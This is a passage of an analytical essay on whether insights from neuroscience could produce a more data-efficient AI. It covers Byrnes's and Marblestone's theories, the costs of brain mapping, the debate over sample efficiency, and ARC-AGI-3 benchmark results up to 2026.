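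He doesn't claim to know what the algorithm is. He writes that researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about the six layers, and that the simulations based on them are toy models. Hawkins's theory, which also assumes a uniform cortex, has so far produced a system that recognises objects.

Kurzweil made a similar argument from the size of the genome, and both arguments have a gap, because a short algorithm can still be hard to find. But Byrnes's argument requires much less progress in neuroscience than Kurzweil's. In the post *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he called understanding the brain well enough to build something like it "a dramatically easier task" than understanding the brain. He compared it to knowing how to train a convolutional network, which engineers can do even if they can't explain what the trained connections do.

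Marblestone made a similar point when Patel asked him what anyone would learn from a perfect map of a brain, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He wants to describe the brain's architecture, learning rules and training signals, but not how a particular person's neurons represent the Golden Gate Bridge. Much of the pessimism that the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre collected doesn't apply to this narrower goal, since most of its respondents had a complete understanding in mind. Hinton's failure is more relevant, since he was looking only for the learning rule, which Marblestone's description would have to include.

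Byrnes argues that a much better algorithm could exist even though companies that spend billions on AI haven't found it. He points out that people put wheels on suitcases long after they could have, and that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. The examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they don't help predict when someone will find the algorithm, because no trend would have predicted when suitcases would get wheels.

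### Byrnes's dates

Byrnes says nobody knows when the new kind of AI will arrive, but he gave several numerical estimates in June 2025. He defines superintelligence as a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

| What he estimated | His figure |
|---|---|
| Time until AGI of this kind | Probably 5 to 25 years, so between 2030 and 2050 |
| Computing power needed to train it | About a thousandth of what GPT-4 took |
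| Research needed to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence | Perhaps 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for that step | 0 to 2 years |

GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the second figure comes to 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At full speed, ten would need 2 million seconds, or 23 days, which is close to his guess of a couple of weeks. The numbers are consistent, but they all depend on his opinions about what the brain computes.

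He thinks 2030 is possible because only five years separated the first large language models from GPT-4. Given where the research stood in 2025, he doubts it will happen sooner. Neither end of the range comes from a measured trend in neuroscience. In terms of Yudkowsky's formula, Byrnes expects one discovery to raise *K* so far that *R* falls below the computing power of a small company.

This is the most extreme forecast in the debate about how neuroscience could change the pace of AI. A reader who replied to the post at length expected the new method to be weak and inefficient at first, then improve over years as people combined it with language models and ran it on huge clusters. The reader estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to get from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best player. Byrnes argues that progress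 would be slow only if something let a system do impressive work but kept it from becoming superintelligent, and he can't see what that would be. The history of AI mostly supports the reader's view, since the first version of a new method has usually been inefficient. Convolutional networks, for example, took decades to become practical.

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau". He said that chess programs haven't plateaued either, since they still get better at chess. He now says that language models will never match people in some respects, mainly in inventing new concepts and building further concepts on them for years. He also admitted that the models can do more than he would have guessed if forced to.

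Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human data. He doubts that they would build up new knowledge as humanity did. Nobody can run that test. When his host suggested that AI might soon be able to do most paid jobs anyway, Byrnes thought it wouldn't but had no firm opinion.

When Byrnes added a note to the 2025 post in July 2026, he left his forecast of "5 to 25 years" unchanged. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* still says today's language models fall short of AGI. His claim about them is now narrower, which makes it easier to defend but harder to test before 2030.

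### Training signals written by evolution

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected training signals. Language models learn mostly from one simple goal, predicting the next piece of text. Since 2016, Marblestone has argued that evolution built many specific goals into the brain, which vary by brain area and stage of development. Byrnes agrees that these signals exist, but expects them to matter mainly for safety, because they make people care about one another. He expects the gain in ability to come from the cortex's learning algorithm.

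Genes cannot specify a reward for pleasing a respected colleague, because they cannot determine in advance which neurons will represent colleagues. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem with "Thought Assessors", groups of neurons that learn to predict what the steering part is about to do.

In an invented example, a newborn's steering part contains a crude detector that fires at anything with two dark spots above a third, as a face has. The cortex is learning to recognise many things, including a parent's voice and the light of a lamp. An assessor receives the cortex's signals for the voice and the lamp and gives each a weight, starting at 0. It predicts whether the detector will fire by adding up the weights of the signals that are present. It then subtracts this prediction from the outcome, which is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it doesn't, and adds half of this error to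 the weight of each signal that was present.

| What the baby notices | Detector | Prediction | Voice's weight afterwards | Lamp's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and lamp, then a face | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lamp alone, no face | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Voice and lamp, then a face | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Lamp alone, no face | 0 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

If this continues, the voice's weight approaches 1 and the lamp's approaches 0. The assessor will then respond to the voice even in the dark, when the detector receives no input. Later the cortex forms a more general representation of a person, which becomes active at the sound of footsteps or the sight of someone's back. If this representation predicts faces better than the voice does, it gains weight in the same way. The steering part can now reward the child for paying attention to people, although its own detector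 still recognises only three dark spots. The cortex learned the concept of a person by finding patterns, and the detector marked it as important.

Shimon Ullman and two colleagues published a computer model of a similar process in 2012. It starts with a simple detector for events in which one thing sets another in motion, and labels the likely cause as a hand. If it also has an innate face detector, it can learn to judge where people are looking, on the assumption that they tend to look towards hands. The model shows that simple signals can train harder concepts, though infants may do it differently.

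Patel pointed out that signals like these would take up little room in the genome. He imagined a thousand of them, each written as one line of computer code. At 100 characters a line, that comes to 100,000 bytes, less than half a per cent of the 25 million that Kurzweil allowed for the brain's design.

### The cost of finding out

Marblestone says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from proven. He wants to test it by comparing brains: how many kinds of dopamine signal they have, whether the prefrontal cortex connects to hearing areas in the same pattern as to visual ones, and how the steering circuits of a mouse differ from those of a shrew or a small primate. Researchers could study each question in separate experiments, but he thinks a connectome would let them answer many at once, especially if it also showed which molecules are at each synapse.

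Marblestone told Patel that a Wellcome Trust report had estimated that the first mouse connectome would cost several billion dollars. E11 Bio, a Convergent Research project, hopes to work with others in the field to reduce this to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, so even at $10 million to $30 million for a mouse, mapping a human brain the same way would cost $10 billion to $30 billion. Marblestone isn't sure that anyone needs to map every human neuron. He would start with a whole mouse brain, a human steering subsystem and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts, which would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars.

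Marblestone said that doing this in ten years would take "a really big push". He points to DNA sequencing, which he says became about a million times cheaper in ten years after American funders had companies compete to lower the cost. His hopes for the mouse depend on costs falling only about a hundredfold. But he is raising money for this work, so his estimate is likely to be optimistic.

Even if the estimate is right, a ten-year project that started today would finish at about the time Marblestone expects AGI. His own guess is around ten years, though he holds it loosely. He concedes that the maps would make little difference if AI transforms the world within a few years.

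### Objections from neuroscientists

In 2019 Anthony Zador, who later led the case for NeuroAI, argued that animals owe most of their abilities to wiring specified by their genes rather than to clever learning algorithms. Many animals can walk or find food soon after birth, before they could have learned much. Byrnes's model attributes such behaviour to the steering part. This answer is consistent, but it could explain away almost any innate ability. An experiment would count against the model only if it found detailed innate knowledge in the cortex itself.

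Experiments with faces come close to such a test. In 2017 Margaret Livingstone's laboratory at Harvard reported that monkeys raised without seeing any faces had not developed the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, as Byrnes would predict. But the monkeys also looked at hands more than at faces, which counts against the idea that an innate detector draws attention to faces. In 2008, however, Yoichi Sugita had found that monkeys raised in a similar way preferred faces to other objects. The first step of the worked example is therefore still in dispute, at least for monkeys.

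The cortex also varies more than a single repeating design would suggest. In 2008 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compared nine primate species and a tree shrew, and found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varies up to about threefold between species. Marblestone thinks genes can change an algorithm's settings without changing the algorithm, much as engineers give one neural network more layers than another. He may be right, but nobody can tell which differences are only settings without knowing the algorithm.

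György Buzsáki, who studies the brain's rhythms, has a more basic objection. According to Marblestone, Buzsáki thinks the concepts of psychology and AI are inventions, and that neuroscientists should start from the brain and develop a new vocabulary. Marblestone would fund both approaches. He guesses that AI's vocabulary will more or less work, because temporal-difference learning already seems to describe part of what dopamine does.

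### Objections from AI researchers

Some readers of Byrnes's post *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that the cortex has a secret left to find. One commenter quoted the researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter noted that several recent designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another, who had modelled the basal ganglia, a set of structures beneath the cortex, thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and expected AGI to be a language model with extra parts that do the work of the areas under the cortex. If that commenter is right, Marblestone is looking in a better place than Byrnes.

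Marblestone suggested that any area of the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part. It might predict a sound from a picture, or the missing middle of a sentence from its beginning and end, whereas a language model is trained mainly to continue a text. Patel asked whether engineers could get the same benefits by training an ordinary network to predict everything from everything. "That may be the way," Marblestone replied, though he thought the brain might do it more flexibly. He conceded that language models learned language without the social instincts that help children, and said he wasn't strongly claiming that they can't reach AGI.

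AI companies have also begun to write many specific training signals. Byrnes believes they spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and practice tasks, especially for programming. If AI mainly needs a variety of signals, engineers may find the useful ones by trial and error, and a list of what evolution rewards in animals such as squirrels would help them little. Neuroscience would have more to offer if AI instead needs a method for connecting a fixed reward to concepts the learner has not yet formed.

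### Whether AI could speed up the search

AI is already reducing the human labour needed to map brains. Software traced most of the fruit fly's connectome, but people still spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a mouse brain would take 500 times as long, or about 17,000 person-years. In 2025 researchers at Google reported that their tracing system, PATHFINDER, made about a tenth as many errors on the long fibres of mouse neurons as the best earlier method. E11 Bio labelled neurons with combinations of proteins so that software could recognise a cell again after losing track of it, and reported that this made tracing eight times more accurate.

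These are measured gains on small samples of tissue. The larger figures are projections, such as Google's estimate that people could check a map up to 84 times faster, or E11 Bio's hope of improving accuracy a hundredfold. Even an 84-fold gain would reduce only the cost of correcting errors. If correcting errors takes 80% of a project's budget and preparing and imaging the tissue takes the other 20%, the total would fall to 0.8/84 + 0.2, or about 21% of the original, nearly all of it for preparation and imaging.

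AI models can also predict neural activity, as the MICrONS researchers showed in mice. ZAPBench, which researchers at Google and two partner institutions released in 2025, tests how well a program can predict the next 30 seconds of activity from a short recording of more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish. The team is also mapping the connections between the same fish's neurons, which will let people test Marblestone's expectation that software can learn to predict activity from wiring. Accurate predictions would reduce the number of experiments needed, but researchers would still have to work out the learning rule.

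Progress may depend more on ideas than on data. Byrnes thinks neuroscientists already have an "overhang" of 100,000 papers, full of details that engineers could quickly use once somebody understands the main algorithm. Language models are good at finding patterns in such papers. In a late 2024 study, Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues gave language models and neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time, compared with 63% for the neuroscientists. But a model can predict which result is likely without a theory that explains it.

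The company Edison Scientific released Kosmos in November 2025. The system reads papers and analyses data for hours at a time, and has worked on neuroscience among other fields. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate. For statements that interpreted or combined findings, the figure was only 58%. This was the system's weakest area, and finding a theory of the cortex would require this kind of work. Kosmos's collaborators estimated that one run did six months of their work, but they did not measure this.

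Byrnes expects language models to help researchers the way other software has, but not to find the new algorithm by themselves. If they do become good enough to find it, they may not need the brain maps. They could invent and test learning algorithms directly on computers, where an experiment takes hours and requires no mouse brain tissue.

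## The claim that AI lacks people's ability to learn from little data

Byrnes thinks language models will never match people at inventing new concepts. The more common argument that AI still lacks a principle of intelligence is based on how much data it needs to learn, which is easier to measure than inventiveness. A person can learn a new word, tool or game from a few examples, while neural networks have usually needed thousands or millions.

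Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gershman made the best-known version of the argument in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that people learn quickly because they bring certain abilities to every new task. Two of these appear in infancy. The first is intuitive physics. At about two months, babies already expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. The second is intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals. People also build models of what causes what, assemble new concepts from familiar parts, and use what they learned on earlier tasks to learn later ones faster.

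The four researchers took no position on whether these abilities are innate, and said that experience might produce some of them. So they could still be right if a machine acquired intuitive physics in training, but they would be wrong if a machine learned as fast as people without anything like intuitive physics.

### Learning to play Frostbite

One of their two test tasks was Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, then has to get inside before time runs out. DeepMind's DQN had reached human level on 29 of 49 Atari games, but it did badly at Frostbite, which rewards planning several steps ahead.

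| Player | Experience of the game | Score, compared with a professional's average |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | None | 1.5% |
| DQN | 924 hours | Under 10% |
| DQN with improved replay | 2 hours | Under 3.5% |
| DQN with improved replay | 231 hours | About 46% |
| Two of the paper's authors | 15 to 20 minutes | 155% and 180%, in their best sessions |

The professional had practised for about two hours. The last row comes from an informal test in which the two authors played after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. They were not typical players, but even a much worse result would leave a very large gap. Gershman and his co-authors added that a person who knows the game can adopt a new goal at once, such as losing as quickly as possible or touching every floe exactly once, whereas DQN would need retraining.

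Later programs narrowed the gap. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human reference score on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, including Frostbite, though it needed billions of frames. Researchers then began to limit programs to two hours of play per game. EfficientZero (2021), which learns a model of each game and plans with it, beat the human reference on average across 26 games under this limit, but it reached only a few per cent of the human score on Frostbite. In 2023 a program called BBF got about halfway to the human score on Frostbite in the same two hours. It has no model of the game and nothing resembling intuitive psychology. Its designers made the network larger, trained it more often on each stored frame and periodically reset part of it so that early training would not hinder later learning.

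A reviewer of the 2017 paper objected that the comparison with people was unfair, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of solving related problems, while DQN starts with nothing. The four researchers agreed, and said this was another way of making their own point, that machines shouldn't start from scratch because people never do.

A 2018 experiment shows how much people depend on this head start. Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley had people play a simple game with ladders, keys and spikes, which they finished in about two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects and changed how they behaved, so that everyday knowledge no longer helped, people needed over 20 minutes. Much of people's speed in such games therefore comes from knowledge they already have, which a machine could in principle acquire too.

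### Handwritten characters

The other test used letters from unfamiliar alphabets. After seeing one example of a letter, people can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, draw new examples of it, break it into strokes and invent other letters in the same style. A network that recognises digits well had typically trained on 6,000 examples of each digit.

Lake, Tenenbaum and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had already built a program that comes close to people on this task. It represents each letter as a short set of instructions for a pen, made of strokes and the relations between them, and searches for the instructions most likely to have produced the image. Given one example of a letter, it picked the wrong match from 20 options 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people. When the three reviewed later work in 2019, they found that neural networks had become much better at recognizing letters,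 partly because researchers had adopted easier versions of the test. Progress had been slower on drawing letters, breaking them into parts and inventing new ones.

Since then, researchers have obtained some of the abilities on the 2017 list by training fairly ordinary networks. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of tiny invented languages, each with a few example phrases. When tested on a new language, it combined the words correctly in ways it hadn't seen about 82% of the time, compared with 81% for people. The network had no built-in grammar and learned how to put parts together by training on many similar tasks.

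Neural networks can also acquire intuitive physics through training. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained networks to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos, then showed them physically impossible scenes, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. The networks' predictions were much further off for the impossible scenes, even when a network had trained on only a week of video. By contrast, a system that Gershman and his co-authors discussed in 2017 needed at least 100,000 pictures to judge whether a tower of two to four blocks would fall.

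These results support the 2017 list, because the abilities on it helped, but they also show that engineers can give AI at least some of those abilities without first finding out how they work in infants.

### Counting words

The most often quoted measure of the gap is the number of words a learner needs to acquire a language. Estimates of how many words children hear range from about 2 to 7 million a year. Developers count tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an English token averages about three quarters of a word.

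| Learner | Words of language |
|---|---|
| Child by age 5 | 10 to 35 million |
| Child by age 13 | 26 to 91 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Over 200 billion |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | About 11 trillion |

Llama 3.1 trained on at least 100,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. A person who hears 5 million words a year would need more than two million years to hear as many words as the model trained on.

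Since 2023, a contest called BabyLM has tested how much a model can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child gets. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026), one track allows fewer than 100 million words of training data and another fewer than 10 million, while current large models use trillions. Many of the tests concern grammar. In one, the model has to give a higher probability to "the cats annoy Tim" than to "the cats annoys Tim".

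The organisers reported in 2023 that the winning entries, trained on at most 100 million words, did better on the contest's evaluation than models trained on trillions. But the evaluation mostly covers grammar and short exercises in understanding text, and the winners lack a large model's knowledge and its ability to write programs. The result suggests that models need most of the trillions of words to learn about the world, and far fewer to learn English grammar.

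The winning methods are engineers' ideas for getting more practice out of the same text, and they draw little on the study of children. Many teams in 2023 tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple sentences and moving on to harder ones, and most of them gained nothing. In 2025, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the best entry for language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words and changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined this with ordinary next-word prediction.

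The conditions are also less like a child's than the name suggests. Entrants may train their models on the text ten times and use as much computing power as they like. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computing power tended to score higher, so scaling helps even when the data are fixed. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first year's collections was of a kind a child might plausibly encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia articles. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a 2026 track covering English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese. Results in several languages will help show whether the methods work only for English.

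### What the word count leaves out

Evolution is the most obvious omission. A child's brain has been shaped by hundreds of millions of years in which animals with worse brains left fewer descendants, while a neural network starts with random connections. If evolution counts as training, the child has had far more of it than any model. But Kurzweil's figures for the genome suggest that it can pass on little detailed knowledge. Evolution more likely provided a good way of learning, which may be what AI lacks.

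Children don't learn from little data if what they see is counted. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about 2 million bytes a second from the eyes. That comes to 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000, or about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, roughly as much as all the text that a large language model is trained on.

His estimate applies better to learning about the physical world than to learning language. Children born blind learn to speak on nearly the usual schedule, so visual data can't be what lets children learn language from so few words. Vision does make it easier to learn what some words refer to. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. When given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture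 about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The comparison also depends on when one starts counting the data. Hinton preferred to compare a student with a model that has already been trained. In a similar comparison reported in 2024, Google researchers gave the Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea, along with a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, but did clearly worse than that person when translating from Kalamang. It learned from the materials in its prompt, without any change to its connections. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of the book came from its example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar, which a human student would presumably use.

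The claim that AI is less sample-efficient than people can mean two things. It can mean that an untrained model needs far more data than a newborn child to become competent, which is true of today's language models. It can also mean that a trained model needs more data than an adult to learn one more thing, which has become much harder to defend.

### Sutskever's missing principle

Ilya Sutskever thinks AI still lacks people's ability to learn from little data. At MIT in 2023, he guessed that one to three big ideas remained to be borrowed from the brain. He has since left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates the interview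 to 25 November.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when told about the second.

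Sutskever based his argument that people have a better way of learning on how old different skills are. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but this is weak evidence, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and movement. Sutskever remembers being able to recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, yet people learn them faster and more reliably than models do. He concluded that people may "have just better machine learning, period", and that there must therefore be a machine learning principle that AI researchers could use. He said he had opinions about what it is but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

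The inference from recent skills to a general principle is plausible but uncertain. A programmer may be reusing much older abilities, such as keeping track of objects, following a sequence of causes or guessing what someone else intended. Nearly everyone who learns to program has spent at least a decade learning other things. Sutskever himself mentioned another possible explanation, that neurons do more computation than people think. If so, a better algorithm would not be enough.

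Sutskever also suggested that people have a robust internal sense of how well they are doing, which lets a learner driver correct mistakes without a teacher. He linked this sense to emotion, citing a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. This is close to Marblestone's view that evolution built many training signals into the brain. But Sutskever thought models could do the same things without such a signal, though more slowly, so he does not regard it as the missing principle.

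Sutskever forecast that a system able to learn as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2030 and 2045. Until then, he expected existing methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He divided recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025 and a new age of research, and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform AI. He also argued that testing an idea need not take much compute, since no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. SSI had raised $3 billion, and Sutskever said it had made good progress in the past year, but he described no results, so outsiders can't assess the principle or tell whether it came from studying people.

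### LeCun's and Griffiths's alternatives

In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported LeCun's view that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine needs a model of the physical world that lets it predict the results of its actions, and that text contains too little of the necessary information. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which aims to build such models.

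His method differs from next-word prediction in what it predicts. A network first converts a video into a compact internal description, then learns to predict the description of a missing part from the rest. The description can omit details such as the individual leaves on a tree, so the network doesn't have to predict them. Garrido and colleagues used this method in their physics experiment, where networks that predicted individual pixels did much worse.

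The largest published demonstration is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group released in June 2025, when he was still at Meta. After training on internet video and then on 62 hours of video from a robot arm, it could control arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. Sixty-two hours is impressively little robot experience, but the first stage of training used more than a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake. The method may be better suited to the physical world than a language model, but so far it also learns from a vast amount of data.

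In his 2026 book, *The Laws of Thought*, Griffiths argues for the importance of inductive bias. Tenenbaum's number game shows why a learner needs an inductive bias. A computer picks a rule and gives four numbers between 1 and 100 that fit it: 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people guess "powers of two", although "even numbers" also fits.

Suppose the computer chooses at random among the numbers that fit its rule. Six powers of two lie in the range (leaving out 1), so the probability of getting any particular four in a row is (1/6)<sup>4</sup>. For the 50 even numbers, it is (1/50)<sup>4</sup>. The examples therefore favour powers of two by (50/6)<sup>4</sup>, or about 4,800 to 1. But "powers of two except 32" has only five members, so the examples favour it over all powers of two by (6/5)<sup>4</sup>, or about 2 to 1. Nobody guesses it, because people start out with an inductive bias that makes such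 a rule seem very unlikely.

Griffiths and his colleague Tom McCoy have shown one way to give a neural network such a bias. They wrote down a probabilistic preference for languages with simple rules, used it to generate thousands of artificial languages, and trained a network to learn each one from a few examples. Afterwards the network could learn new artificial languages from little data, as a much slower statistical model could. This shows clearly how a theory of learning can lead to a better design, but when they went on to train the network on natural language, using millions of words of speech to children, it predicted the text only slightly better than an ordinary network.

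Other groups have founded laboratories to work on the same problem. François Chollet and Mike Knoop started Ndea in January 2025 to combine neural networks with a search for short programs, the approach that had worked for handwritten characters. Flapping Airplanes, which launched a year later with $180 million, is trying to build models that need far less training data, and takes the brain as proof that this is possible. None of these laboratories has produced a system that displaced large language models.

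### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

Chollet also created the test on which the argument has changed fastest. His foundation, ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to discover the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people who had never seen the games solved all of them, while every leading model scored below 1%.

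The score compares a model's moves with those of the second-best of ten people who played the game for the first time. If that person needed *h* moves on a level and the model needed *a*, the model's score on the level is

(*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.

A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets 1%. The formula is harsh, but the scores at launch were low because the models were failing nearly every level. ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the human number of moves, and a model that barely finished every level within that limit would still score (1/5)², or 4%.

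| Model, in order of release | Score in ARC Prize's common test setup |
|---|---|
| Best model at the launch in March 2026 | 0.37%, later revised to 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

The middle scores come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Alberto extended the line and guessed that models would master the test by the end of the year. The last score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model would score 62.7% if it solved every level with about 26% more moves than the person.

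A model's score depends heavily on how much it may remember between moves. In the common setup, it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also describes a setup in which the model keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, and Astra scored 99.9% that way. OpenAI had complained about the common setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Once GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Its overall score with the same settings was 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted such settings if they are available to every customer and weren't designed for the test.

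A model can score well on a test because people learned how the test works and wrote that knowledge into the software around the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* records that in April ARC Prize wrote as much human insight as it could into such software, and the combination of model and software scored 95.3% on the public games. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software written by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

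Developers could also have trained newer models on similar games, because the format has been public since March. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on his own private puzzle games and found a much smaller gain over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined its rules in an unusual way. The Decoder notes that Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 and that targeted training is a plausible factor. It is also unclear how much of the rise came from scaling alone, because the companies may have found new ideas they haven't published.

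### Sample efficiency in the new games

Moves measure experience, so ARC-AGI-3 tests fairly directly how quickly a trained model learns something new. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. In 2017, people learned Frostbite in minutes, while DQN played for 924 hours and still did badly. In simple games of this kind, machines now have the advantage, at least when the learner starts with a lot of prior knowledge, which is the condition Gershman and his co-authors thought appropriate.

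The way Astra plays also fits their account. It built compact models of unfamiliar games, wrote the mechanics as logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Opus 5 had earlier written equations for reflections. A small language model that treats each game as a programming problem won the first milestone prize in the 2026 contest for open-source systems (ARC Prize, 2026). So the model building that the 2017 paper recommended seems to be useful, but language models learned it through training, without cognitive scientists first having to explain how people do it.

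The scores don't test the first claim, that models need far more data than a child to become competent, because they count Astra's moves but not its training data. They also leave out its thinking between moves, and the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. The games are also turn-based and much simpler than a kitchen or a road, where LeCun expects language models to fail. Working out one game is also different from the continual learning that Sutskever had in mind, in which a system starts a job with little knowledge and improves at it for years. A model trained on 100 million words that played these games as well as a teenager would be much better evidence that engineers had closed the whole gap.

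Smaller systems have improved quickly too. In 2025 the best entry in ARC Prize's contest on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of picture puzzles, solved 24%. ARC Prize announced the results of the next contest on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's winning system solved 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet connection, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. These figures come from a press release by the winners, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Each puzzle gives only a few examples of its rule, so this is another case of an already trained system learning quickly.
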